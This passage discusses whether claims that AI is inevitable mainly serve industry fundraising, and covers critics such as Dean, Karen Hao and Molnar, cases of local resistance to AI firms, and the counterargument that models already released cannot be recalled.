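Dean thinks the claim that AI is inevitable is mainly a way of raising money. Companies need enormous sums to build what they say is certain to come, and if they stopped saying so, investors might not fund it and AI would become less certain. She thinks the claim rests on a belief about human nature, that anyone who can gain wealth and power will do so. On her reading, "AI is inevitable" means that powerful people can build it and intend to.

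The journalist Karen Hao has argued for years that the rhetoric of AI's inevitability is a political choice. *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026) summarises Hao's view that such talk closes off debate, concentrates power and shields a few corporations from accountability. Molnar helped to create the AI Resist List, a database of opposition to the industry around the world. In one case, a Japanese union petitioned a labour commission to make IBM disclose the data its AI used in setting wages, and won a favourable settlement. In another, residents of New Mexico sued their county for approving a huge data centre for OpenAI.

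These cases show that people can change where companies build AI and how employers use it. They are weak evidence that anyone can stop the technology, since a company that loses one site can look for another. Molnar says the list is not meant to show that resistance always succeeds.

The best answer to these critics is that a claim can serve someone's interests and still be true. Oil companies, for example, have an interest in saying that the world will need oil next year, which is true. A reader of Dean's essay replied that developers already give AI models away, and that one person created OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread very quickly in early 2026. More modest rhetoric from the industry would not bring back the released models or end the rivalry between the United States and China. As boyd and Oldenburg and Papyshev point out, critics can also sound fatalistic when they present the harms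 of AI as certain.

This answer is convincing for models that people can already download. It is weaker for the next generation of frontier models, because those still need data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars. If investors lost faith, people would keep using existing models, but a laboratory that wanted to train a much larger one would have to find someone else to pay for it.
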